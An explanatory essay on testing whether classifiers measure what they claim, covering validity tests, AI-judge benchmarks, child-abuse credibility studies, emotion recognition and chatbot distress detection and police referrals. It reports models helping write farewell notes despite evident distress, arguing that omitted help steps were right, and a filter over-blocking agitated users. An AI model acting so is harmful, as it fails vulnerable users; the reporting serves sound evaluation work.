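*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a classifier predicts the wrong outcome. The evaluator names at least one acceptable outcome, such as a diagnosis of depression, and one the classifier should not be predicting, such as anxiety or chronic pain, which may need different treatment. The classifier passes if it predicts the acceptable outcomes better than the unacceptable ones. All of these outcomes can be proxy labels, as long as the acceptable ones are closer to the target state.

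In one demonstration, a model uses test scores and college grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable outcomes are first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The unintended outcome is race in one test and gender in another.

1. On a held-out set of students, convert the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome, such as the probability of passing the bar or of being white.
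2. For every student in a second set, calculate a loss for each outcome. The loss is a penalty that grows as the probability given to the true answer shrinks. A common choice is −ln(probability).
3. Rank each student's four losses from 1 (best predicted) to 4 (worst predicted).
4. Average the ranks of the unintended outcome, then shuffle the losses at random within each student many times and recalculate the average. The model passes if the real average is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

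The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 46% of students and the best for 2%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A version trained to remove information about race failed too. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive, because it can also mean the sample was too small.

The failure on race is less damning than it looks, because a score of pure noise would have failed in almost the same way. Since 93% of students in these data are white, a model with no information can give everyone a 93% probability of being white, and its loss on each white student is only 0.07. For first-year grades, the best it can do is give everyone a probability of 50%, with a loss of 0.69 on every student. Race would then be the best-predicted outcome for about 93% of students, provided that fewer than 93% passed the bar exam, as the paper's other figures suggest.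 Coston converts the scores to probabilities separately for each outcome to remove the effect of different base rates. This makes the probabilities correct on average, but a lopsided outcome is still easier to predict than an evenly split one.

Other figures in the paper better support the suspicion about race. The model's C index, which doesn't depend on the base rate, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the model separates white from non-white students better than it separates good from mediocre ones.

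This flaw makes the test too easy to pass when the state is rare. Suppose 1% of messages come from suicidal writers and 30% are about fiction. Random numbers would have an average loss of about 0.06 for the suicidal state and 0.61 for fiction, so they would easily pass. An evaluator can fix this by choosing a sample with as many messages from suicidal writers as from others, and as many about fiction as about other things.

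Coston also tested COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The test did not show that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. This result has the same weakness, because under-25s were a fairly small minority. COMPAS narrowly failed the same comparison for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025. A pass would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime, because re-arrest also depends on whom the police watch.

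### Taking away the relevant content

Another test is to give a simple predictor everything except the content that matters and count the labels it still gets right. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to public datasets that developers use to check AI judges, the language models that grade other models' answers. Each item in these datasets is a pair of answers with a label marking the better one. The predictors used only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting, hedging words and short sequences of letters.

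Guessing would match 50% of the labels. The predictors matched between 55% and 67% on the four datasets that contain pairs, and did best on one whose labels are votes by human readers. A judge that agrees with those voters 67% of the time has therefore not shown that it can assess an answer. In another dataset, the developers tried to keep the better answers from being longer than the worse ones, so that a judge could not succeed by preferring longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that the better answer was longer in 40% of pairs, so preferring the shorter answer was right 60% of the time. The 55% came from a dataset that presents every pair in three styles, a design that other developers could copy.

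The worst result was on a dataset where each label depended only on how the answer had been produced. Surface features predicted 99.6% of the labels correctly. Labels are of the same kind when a dataset takes its positive examples from people who announce a diagnosis and its negative examples from random users.

For a distress classifier, a simple predictor might use the length of each message, the time it was sent and the writer's age. It should not use sequences of letters, because five letters can be enough to recognize "suicide". If the simple predictor matches 75% of the labels and the classifier matches 80%, the labels provide little evidence that the classifier responds to what people write about their state. The classifier may still do so, since two programs can reach similar scores in different ways.

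A good result for the simple predictor also doesn't prove that the labels are bad, because suicidal people may really write shorter messages or write more at night. Testing the predictor on data that someone else collected differently can help settle this. A real relationship should mostly hold in the new data, while one caused by how the original data was collected should disappear. Chen and colleagues could run this test on only 2 of 20 combinations of datasets, because the others used incompatible labels. The predictors did much worse on the new data, so most of what they had learned was specific to one dataset. Testing on a new population is also a good check of the classifier itself, and it showed that the schizophrenia models failed on clinical patients.

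### Changing one thing at a time

Evaluators can also write pairs of texts that differ in a single respect. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from 186 real job descriptions and had language models write resumes that exactly met the requirements. In some pairs, they removed a required qualification from one resume or added a preferred one, so that one candidate was clearly better. In other pairs, the qualifications were identical, and only names or awards that suggested the candidate's race and gender differed. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the better candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs, but the models tested did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates.

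A classifier has to do well both on pairs of texts that differ in a relevant way and on pairs that don't, because a program that gives every text the same score never reacts to an irrelevant change. Chen and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in seven AI judges, mostly small, cheap models, that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the style or word order, while others made the claim broader or more certain, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 32% of the edits that should have changed it, with the best judge reaching 56%.

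Three human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict, so that the researchers were not testing one model against another model's output. The researchers excluded two kinds of supposedly harmless edit because the annotators disagreed about them. Both kinds lengthened sentences, and some of the padding, such as "as is well known", added a new claim. The same could easily happen with messages about suicide, where readers could disagree about whether adding "lol" to "I want to die" changes the meaning or only the style.

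A more basic difficulty is that editing a message does not change the writer's state, whereas editing a resume changes the qualifications it presents. An evaluator can change "I have the pills ready" to "my character has the pills ready", but even if clinicians all agree that the classifier's output should change, this only tests how it handles text. The evaluator can get closer to varying the state itself by comparing messages the same person wrote at different times. A student who reports suicidal thoughts one week and none a month later still has the same dialect and is nearly the same age, but her topics may have changed. A breakup, for example, can affect both what she feels and what she writes about.

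### Judging real allegations with known answers

In some cases of alleged abuse, a confession, a recording or medical evidence shows what happened. *Improving Credibility Assessment in Child Sexual Abuse Allegations* (Hershkowitz, Fisher and colleagues, 2007) used such cases to test 42 experienced Israeli investigators. The investigators read transcripts of interviews in which children had reported sexual abuse, and rated how likely each report was to be true. Independent evidence, which they did not see, supported half of the reports and contradicted the other half. Some of the interviewers had followed the structured protocol from the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, and others had not.

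Herman (2008), in *Kuehnle/Connell Book Chapter Supplement*, reanalyzed the 168 ratings. He counted an investigator as accepting a report if she rated it quite likely or very likely.

| | Interviews without the protocol | Interviews with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| True reports accepted | 38% | 95% |
| False reports accepted | 40% | 48% |
| Likelihood ratio of acceptance | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| C index | 0.54 | 0.81 |

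Without the interview protocol, the investigators could not tell true reports from false ones. With it, they recognized nearly all the true reports but still accepted about half of the false ones. Hershkowitz and colleagues likewise found that accuracy improved significantly only for reports that the evidence supported. Better interviews seem to make children's accounts fuller and more convincing, which helps investigators judge them correctly when they are true.

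A likelihood ratio of 2 is only weak evidence, even though a C index of 0.81 would look respectable in a paper about a classifier. The ratio rises to 3.5 under a stricter cutoff that counts only "very likely" as acceptance, with investigators accepting 67% of the true reports and 19% of the false ones from protocol interviews. Herman concludes that such judgments are too inaccurate for decisions that could change someone's life.

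The figures are less certain than they may appear, because the 168 ratings cover only 24 transcripts. If the transcripts were evenly divided, the 48% is based on six false reports, so one unusually convincing child could have changed it a lot. The two columns also describe different children, since each child had only one kind of interview. In about a third of the ratings, the investigators thought no judgment was possible. In a real case they could look for more evidence, especially when they couldn't reach a judgment.

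The ratio of 2 also shouldn't be used as the value of a child's disclosure. Lyon, Ahern and Scurich (2012), in *Interviewing Children Versus Tossing Coins*, complain that critics confuse how well a disclosure separates abused children from others with how well adults separate true disclosures from false ones. The Israeli study addresses only the second, because every child in it had disclosed abuse. A disclosure can be strong evidence even if adults are bad at spotting false ones, because few children who have not been abused say they have.

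### What provable cases leave out

Proving that abuse never happened is very difficult. Herman reports that one review of 1,100 cases found strong evidence against the allegation in only 13. This count is weak evidence of how common false allegations are, because a denial can't rule out abuse the way a confession can establish it. Researchers who need false reports have to use the few that someone could disprove, such as those with an impossible date or place. False reports that no one could disprove may be easier or harder to recognize.

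Proof of abuse is more common. Herman (2010), in *The role of corroborative evidence in child sexual abuse evaluations*, found corroborating evidence in 36% of 894 evaluations, and in 54% of those where the professional thought the allegation was probably true. But medical evidence is more likely after penetration than after fondling, so provable cases tend to involve different acts from the rest. Suppose a program recognizes 80% of victims with corroborating evidence and 50% of the others. If 54% of victims have such evidence, the program's sensitivity across all victims is 66%, but testing it only on provable cases would give 80%.

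The rules for choosing cases can also hide errors. *Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse* describes a study that kept 96 of 127 files from Geneva. The researchers dropped any case in which no other evidence confirmed the official assessment of the child's credibility. That is reasonable for studying what credible accounts have in common, but it removes the cases in which the evidence contradicted the assessment, so the sample can't show how often assessments are wrong. The researchers also counted a retraction as confirmation that a report was not credible, although some victims retract true reports.

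### Experiments in which researchers know what happened

Researchers can avoid having to select cases by staging the event themselves. Ahern, Stolzenberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Secret Instructions and Yes/no Questions*, studied 262 children aged four to nine, some of them maltreated, after a minor transgression involving a broken toy. More than two thirds did not mention the transgression in response to open questions. Even if every child in an uneventful play session also said nothing about a broken toy, silence would have a likelihood ratio of at least 0.67, so it would reduce the odds that the toy broke by no more than a third. A program that treated silence as a sign that nothing had happened would make many mistakes here.

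Such experiments also provide a standard for programs said to detect deception. According to Herman, a meta-analysis of 206 studies found that people correctly classified 54% of statements, when guessing would give 50%. They recognized 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, and police officers and other presumed experts did no better than anyone else. A developer can run a program on the same recordings and compare its accuracy with people's.

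A child who keeps quiet about a toy has much less to fear than one who keeps quiet about abuse by a parent, so the children's behavior and a program's accuracy may not carry over to abuse cases. Researchers also can't make someone suicidal for an experiment. Tests on known events are therefore more useful for showing that a method fails under easy conditions than for predicting whether it will work under hard ones.

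### Emotion recognition from faces

Many companies have sold programs that infer emotions from faces, but the industry skipped these tests. The European Union now largely bans such programs in workplaces and schools. They mostly assume that an angry person scowls, a sad person frowns and a happy person smiles. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on this assumption for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

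"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" examined whether people in a given emotional state consistently make the expected face (reliability, which corresponds to sensitivity), whether the face is specific to that state, and whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures. People did make the expected faces more often than chance. But they expressed the same emotion in many ways, and the same face could accompany several emotions or none. For example, a person may scowl because she is concentrating. The Association for Psychological Science, which published the review, mentions that Trobriand Islanders read the supposed fear face as a sign that someone intended to attack.

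*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a later meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face in about 22% of emotional episodes. If a scowl appears in 22% of angry moments and, say, 5% of others, its likelihood ratio is 4.4. That makes a scowl a better sign of anger than nightmares are of abuse, but if someone is angry 5% of the time, a manager who took every scowl as anger would be right only 19% of the time.

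Other emotion researchers replied that Barrett and colleagues were attacking a simple version of the theory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* describes a commentary arguing that expressions are meaningful even though they don't match six emotions one to one. The commentators would measure the voice, head and body as well as the face. Adding these measurements may well improve accuracy, but researchers would have to test the combination against an independent measure of what people feel.

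The strongest newer evidence for shared expressions comes from *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*. Tens of thousands of people in six countries imitated facial expressions and said what the expressions meant. A neural network identified 28 distinct dimensions of expression, and 63% of their meaning was the same across countries. This is good evidence that people widely share an understanding of faces, but it does not show how often people make those faces when they have the corresponding feelings.

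Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have mixed up three questions: how people express what they feel, how accurately others infer it, and how others react to a face regardless of the feeling behind it. They attribute the confusion partly to researchers mostly studying posed faces. A classifier trained on posed smiles can become very good at recognizing what observers call a happy face. If its developers test it against those observers' labels, they will report high accuracy without learning whether anyone in the pictures was happy.

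### A protocol for one classifier

A developer can combine these tests into one plan and decide, before seeing any data, which results would count as failure. Suppose a student counseling service has 5,000 new clients a year. Each writes a message about their problem, and on the same day an interviewer who has not read it asks about suicidal thoughts. About 500 report having them. The developer claims that a program can identify from the message which clients currently have suicidal thoughts.

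| Test | Prediction | The program fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Compare its scores with all 5,000 interviews | C index of 0.80 | C index below 0.70 |
| Choose 800 clients, 200 for each combination of suicidal or not and mentioning death or not, and run Coston's test on them | Predicts suicidal thoughts better than mentions of death | p-value of 0.05 or more |
| Compare it with a simple model that has only age, message length, time of day and whether the message mentions death | C index higher by 0.10 | Advantage below 0.03 |
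| Edit 200 messages to remove the stated suicidal thoughts, and 200 others only in dialect, slang or layout, with clinicians confirming each edit | Changes its verdict in 80% of the first set and 5% of the other | Below 70%, or above 10% |
| Compare messages from the same client in weeks with and without suicidal thoughts | Higher score in the worse week for 70% of clients | 60% or less |
| Use it unchanged at a service in another region | C index of 0.77 | C index below 0.70 |

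The exact limits are a matter of judgment, but the tests catch different faults. Suppose the program only detects mentions of death, which occur in 60% of the suicidal clients' messages and 10% of the other clients' messages. It would have a C index of 0.75 and pass the comparison with the interviews, but in the balanced sample of 800 it would predict mentions of death perfectly and suicidal thoughts no better than chance. It would also do no better than the simple model, and its output would not change when "I want to die" became "my character wants to die".

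Requiring a pass on every test can also reject good programs. A good program with a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests has only a 53% chance of passing all six. The samples should be large enough to raise the chance of passing each test to about 98%, which raises the chance of passing all six to 89%.

The developer should also state in the plan what each failure would mean. A program that fails only the test in the other region could still be useful where it was developed. One that fails only the comparison between weeks may identify clients who tend to have suicidal thoughts, but the developer would have to drop the word "currently" from the claim. Even a program that passes every test has only been shown to find thoughts that clients will admit to an interviewer, because most of these tests count a client who hides them from the interviewer as not suicidal.

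If the program fails and the developer changes it, the new version needs to be tested on new clients. Otherwise the developer can keep adjusting it until it passes by luck. Coston recommends listing all the candidate models before the first test and applying a stricter threshold to account for how many there are.

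## How chatbot companies detect distress and threats

The plan for the counseling service depends on interviewers who ask clients about suicidal thoughts without having read their messages. Chatbot companies look for signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis and planned violence in conversations with hundreds of millions of people, but they have no such interviews to check their results against. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both described their methods and published some figures.

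### From a written category to an action

Staff begin by writing down what counts as a sensitive conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls the definitions "taxonomies" and says that outside clinicians review them. The mental health taxonomy covers signs of psychosis and mania, as well as milder signs such as an isolated delusion. Automated tools then search for conversations that fit these definitions. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among these tools, alongside human review.

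The response depends on the category. The mildest is a banner with helpline numbers, which Anthropic shows on Claude.ai. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model. It also alerts parents when its systems detect acute distress in their child's chats. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported in August that alerts about eating disorders would follow.

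Companies respond more harshly to signs of violence than to signs of distress. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). In serious cases, staff ban the user or contact the police.

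Saltz and Leibowicz compared six AI developers' published policies in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), written for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with partners in industry, universities and civil society. Most of the developers direct people in crisis to helplines, but they disagree about whether the chatbot should keep talking. ChatGPT may suggest a calming exercise, while Google's policy is for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported users to the police for risk of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not report such users, to protect their privacy.

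Anthropic's detector has an unusually broad target. In a December 2025 post, *Protecting the well-being of our users*, Anthropic described it as a small AI model that scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centered on suicide or self-harm. In a later protocol, Anthropic added people who ask how to help someone else in distress. A novelist who gets the banner while writing a story about suicide therefore counts as a correct detection by the company's definition.

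That is a reasonable choice for a banner, which distracts the novelist only briefly. But the detector is meant to flag conversations in which helpline numbers might be useful, whether or not the user is suicidal. If Anthropic published the share of conversations that trigger the banner, that figure would not measure the share of users who are suicidal. The flag would also be a poor reason to alert a parent or an employer.

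### What OpenAI's percentages can mean

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how common three kinds of conversation were.

| Signs of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

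Of 100 million weekly users, 0.07% is 70,000 people and 0.15% is 150,000. OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that might change materially. It warned in a footnote that a detector for such rare cases, like a test for a rare disease, must allow some false positives to catch a useful share of them.

OpenAI didn't say whether 0.07% was the share of users its tools flagged or an estimate corrected for the tools' mistakes. If it was the raw flag rate, the specificity must have been at least about 99.93%, because there can't be more false positives than flags. But the flags could still be mostly right or mostly wrong. With a sensitivity of 90%, the prevalence correction used earlier for a school gives these results:

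| Specificity | True prevalence | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.95% | 0.02% | 29% |
| 99.97% | 0.04% | 57% |
| 99.99% | 0.07% | 86% |

In the second row, the tools flag 70 of every 100,000 users, and 50 of those flags are false. Sensitivity hardly affects the last column. If sensitivity were 45% instead of 90%, the estimated number of psychotic or manic users would double, but about 20 of the 70 flags would still be right.

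The two figures for psychosis and mania are a hint that the flags are not just random noise. Suppose the average user sends 28 messages a week. Then 100,000 users send 2.8 million messages, of which 0.01%, or 280, are flagged for signs of psychosis or mania. Those 280 messages come from 70 users, about four each. If the tools flagged harmless messages at random, nearly every flagged user would have only one flagged message.

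This assumes that both percentages come from the same flags, and it doesn't rule out repeated errors about the same person. Someone who spends a week writing a story about a man who hears voices could easily be flagged wrongly four times.

The 0.15% figure also covers only users who typed something explicit, so it does not estimate how many users are suicidal. McHugh and colleagues found that most people outside psychiatric care who later died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed, which suggests that many suicidal users never type anything explicit.

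### Scores for replies

OpenAI reported 71% to 77% agreement among clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies as desirable or undesirable. The clinicians did not assess whether the users were ill, so even complete agreement about the replies would not have established that.

Even as a measure of agreement about replies, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of replies the clinicians approved of. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If two clinicians each approve of half the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48. If they each approve of 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the same 74% gives a kappa of only 0.19.

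Most of the other published scores also rate replies. In OpenAI's automated tests, its new GPT-5 model scored 91% for compliance with the company's guidelines in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use.

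OpenAI also estimated that bad replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65%. To calculate this, it must have had some way of finding such conversations. If its tools mostly find explicit ones, the estimate is weak evidence of how ChatGPT responds to a user who only hints at suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

In its December 2025 post, Anthropic reported that its newest models replied appropriately to about 99% of single messages with a clear risk and refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 78%. In a harder test, the newer models had to continue real conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which older models had handled badly. They replied appropriately 91% and 73% of the time. Both companies have since replaced the tested models, so the exact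 scores are out of date.

None of these scores rates the classifier that triggers Anthropic's banner. Anthropic says in its protocol that it regularly evaluates its detection systems, and refers readers to the December post for more about its evaluations. The post has results only for Claude's replies. The companies' documents contain the following:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
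| Share of users with signs of a crisis | 0.07% and 0.15% a week | None given |
| Sensitivity and specificity of the detector | None given | None given |
| Share of flags that are right | None given | None given |
| Good replies in tests on suicide and self-harm | 91% | 73% to 99%, depending on the test and model |
| Agreement between clinicians about replies | 71% to 77% | None given |

The third row would be the easiest to fill. Clinicians could read a random sample of flagged conversations and count how many fit the written category. They would still be judging only the text, but the result would show whether OpenAI's tools were closer to the 29% or the 86% in the earlier table.

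### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented failure of such a system involves a ChatGPT user who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's earlier dealings with the attacker in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI's automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then decided that the user had violated the company's usage policy, and OpenAI banned the account. The reviewers also considered whether to tell the police. OpenAI made no referral because they did not find credible and imminent planning, which was the threshold at the time.

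After the authorities released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for catching banned users who return had missed it. NBC Palm Springs reported that families of victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit.

The classifier correctly flagged this case, which would have counted as a true positive in an evaluation. The mistake, if there was one, came at the next stage. High sensitivity at the automated stage would therefore not show that the whole process catches dangerous people.

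O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, with help from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. A user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

It is tempting to conclude that the old threshold was too high, but one missed attacker can't show what a lower threshold would cost. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the owners will go on to attack someone. A strict rule refers 100 accounts to the police, including those of two future attackers. A looser rule would catch two more, but at a price that depends on how much their chats resemble everyone else's:

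| Rule | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Extra referrals per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 2 | |
| Looser, if attackers' chats stand out clearly | 400 | 4 | 150 |
| Looser, if they stand out only a little | 5,000 | 4 | 2,450 |

After an attack, investigators read the attacker's chats and find violent messages that the strict rule let through. They would find these messages whether the second or the third row was true, because the rows differ only in the chats of people who never attacked anyone. Therapists who knew only abused children had the same problem when they listed symptoms.

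OpenAI could partly answer the question by applying the old and new criteria to a sample of its past bans and counting how many more accounts it would refer under the new ones. The count would not show how many of the extra referrals would involve dangerous people.

The case still shows weaknesses that don't depend on how common such cases are. A rule that requires imminent planning is badly suited to finding someone who will attack eight months later, because that person may not have a plan yet. Once the company has banned the account, it can't watch that account for signs of one. The second account shows that a ban doesn't necessarily end someone's use of ChatGPT, so reviewers can't treat a ban as a substitute for a referral.

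Rechecking old bans when the criteria are loosened could be a further safeguard. O'Leary dated the work with experts on the criteria to several months before the letter, so it seems to have begun before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in use by then, a recheck might have flagged this account. The letter contains no commitment to such rechecks, although OpenAI did promise to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

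### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI repeated the looser criteria in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), a policy on violence. On October 30 it gave its first substantial figure, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so the number can't show whether the new criteria led to more referrals. OpenAI also did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many users or conversations they came from, or how many led to an arrest.

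OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

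If he was released on August 13 after 54 days, his detention began around June 20, so his case is probably not one of the 200. The referral may well have been a success, since it may have saved a child's life. But his lawyer denies that he is guilty, and an arrest that resulted from the referral is not independent evidence that the referral was right.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had the same problem as the judges who read children's statements in the Michaels case without a record of the questions. For example, a message like "Yes, tonight" could be the user's own plan or an answer to a suggestion about when to call a helpline.

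Information about Anthropic's referrals comes mainly from outside reports. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), a local news story about police records, counts at least nine reports to the police that year about threats to Anthropic's staff and offices. Five of these concerned threats users made in conversations with Claude. Anthropic gave the police identifying information even in cases where its own security staff doubted the threat was credible.

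Reporting a doubtful threat can be sensible, because the police can check things that a company can't. But the police need to know about the doubts. Otherwise they may treat the report as an expert judgment that the danger is real, which would start a confirmation cascade. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a blog post about two of Anthropic's referrals, the consultant Brinsa (2026) complains that the company has published no threshold for either.

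OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, covering how well its safeguards work. It has not promised any particular figures. A count of referrals would be of little use without the number of accounts reviewed and what the police found. Estimating how many dangerous users the system missed would also require checking accounts it had not flagged.

### Tests by outsiders

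Saltz and Leibowicz prepared their primer for a workshop in March 2026 that brought together AI companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal or had harmed themselves. Participants broadly agreed that companies measuring their own systems against their own rubrics was not enough. They also discussed having a trusted third party hold sensitive conversations for researchers to study. The primer surveys policies and earlier studies, so it has no new accuracy figures, but other groups have since published several large tests.

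The most detailed evaluation is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician edited and approved a list of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. Three AI judges checked the replies of 25 recent models against these lists. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%.

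The judges were fairly reliable by the study's own check. On 75 of the conversations, they agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other (kappa of 0.73 versus 0.64). A panel of three different judges also ranked the models in almost the same order. The researchers work for Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025, and Meta's models were among those tested.

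Rein and colleagues emphasize a gap between recognizing a crisis and acting on it. Replies that met every criterion for recognizing the user's distress still missed at least one recommended step for getting help in 35.3% of cases. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that only 5.5% offered no route to human help at any point, which works out to about 2% of all the conversations in which the model recognized the crisis.

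Even that 2% may not describe what users see, because the researchers sent their messages directly to the models rather than through the companies' apps. A reply without a helpline number lost points even if the app would have shown one in a banner. Longer replies also scored higher, partly because they had more room to meet the criteria.

Much of the gap between the models and the clinicians may come from different standards. When the researchers gave models a criterion they had failed and a reply that met it, the models could usually identify which reply was better by that criterion. Without the criterion, they usually chose their own reply. In 39% of the cases about practical help, they argued that leaving the step out had been right. The study can't establish whether the models or the clinicians were right, and more training in recognizing distress would not resolve a disagreement about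 what to do next.

One finding does concern a detector, a filter that completely blocked one model's replies in 7.5% of conversations. It blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which a user became increasingly agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide, a roughly 43-fold difference. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have counted all of these blocks as safe.

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), newer models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most still helped with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

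### Scripted users and real ones

In all these tests, the script determines the user's state. A clinician who writes a suicidal character puts the signs into the text, so a model that responds to those signs has given the correct response for that script. A real user may leave the signs out or contradict them. Saltz and Leibowicz describe an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was having suicidal thoughts when he told a chatbot that he was not suicidal and was a student doing research. An actual student could truthfully send the same message, so no model could distinguish the two from that message alone.

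If real users learn that a chatbot alerts their parents or the police, some will stop confiding in it. The detector's sensitivity will then fall, even though its score on a fixed set of scripts stays the same.

A scripted test can at least show that a system misses obvious cases. Llama 4 Maverick, an older model from Meta, met 20% of the criteria for recognizing distress in DistressBench. It would presumably do no better with real people who give fewer clues. The best model met 93%, so it can respond to written signs of distress, but the score doesn't measure how many suicidal users it would recognize.

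DistressBench also can't measure false alarms, because every user in it is in distress. A model that treated everybody as suicidal would score very well on recognition. *K-Bench* (2026) improves on this by including users who are not at risk among its 200 simulated patients, and by scoring risk recognition separately from the rest of the conversation.

But 200 cases are far too few to show that a detector is specific enough for a chatbot. Even if all 200 were harmless and a model raised no false alarms, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5%. If 0.15% of users were suicidal, a detector with that rate would be wrong about more than 90% of the people it flagged. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. Those conversations would have to resemble what people actually type, including their fiction, song lyrics and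 jokes.

To find out how well a detector works on real users, a company would need information about them from outside their chats. It could invite a random sample of flagged and unflagged users to answer a confidential questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, with help available to anyone who wanted it. Suppose the detector flags 0.15% of users, and half of the flagged respondents and 1% of the unflagged respondents report suicidal thoughts that week. Among 100 million users, the detector would have found 75,000 people with suicidal thoughts and missed about a million, for a sensitivity of 7%.

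A detector with these results could still be useful, since half of its flags would be correct and it may find the people in most immediate danger. But the company could not claim that the detector finds most users with suicidal thoughts. The questionnaire would also miss people who hide their thoughts from researchers, and those who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Bloom and colleagues' study of what teenagers typed on their phones suggests such research is possible, at least on a small scale.

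## Judging a classifier by what happens after a flag

Whether it is good enough for half of a detector's flags to be right depends on what happens to the people it flags. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is in the target state. Let B be the benefit of acting if the person is in that state, and C the harm of acting if not, both compared with doing nothing. Acting does more good than harm on average when

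pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. Suppose a banner with helpline numbers does ten times as much good to a suicidal person as harm to anyone else. Then B is 10C, and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If a police visit does as much good to a suicidal person as harm to anyone else, its threshold is 50%. A score that means a 20% probability that someone is suicidal would then justify the banner but not the visit.

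These values are illustrative, and people will disagree about them. A parent who has lost a child to suicide may think that B for a police visit is ten times C, and a family that police once woke by mistake may think the opposite. Some organizations have already chosen a ratio. Staff at Cerebral decided that one missed crisis was as bad as 20 false alarms, which implies a threshold of 1/21, or about 5%, for having a specialist look at a message.

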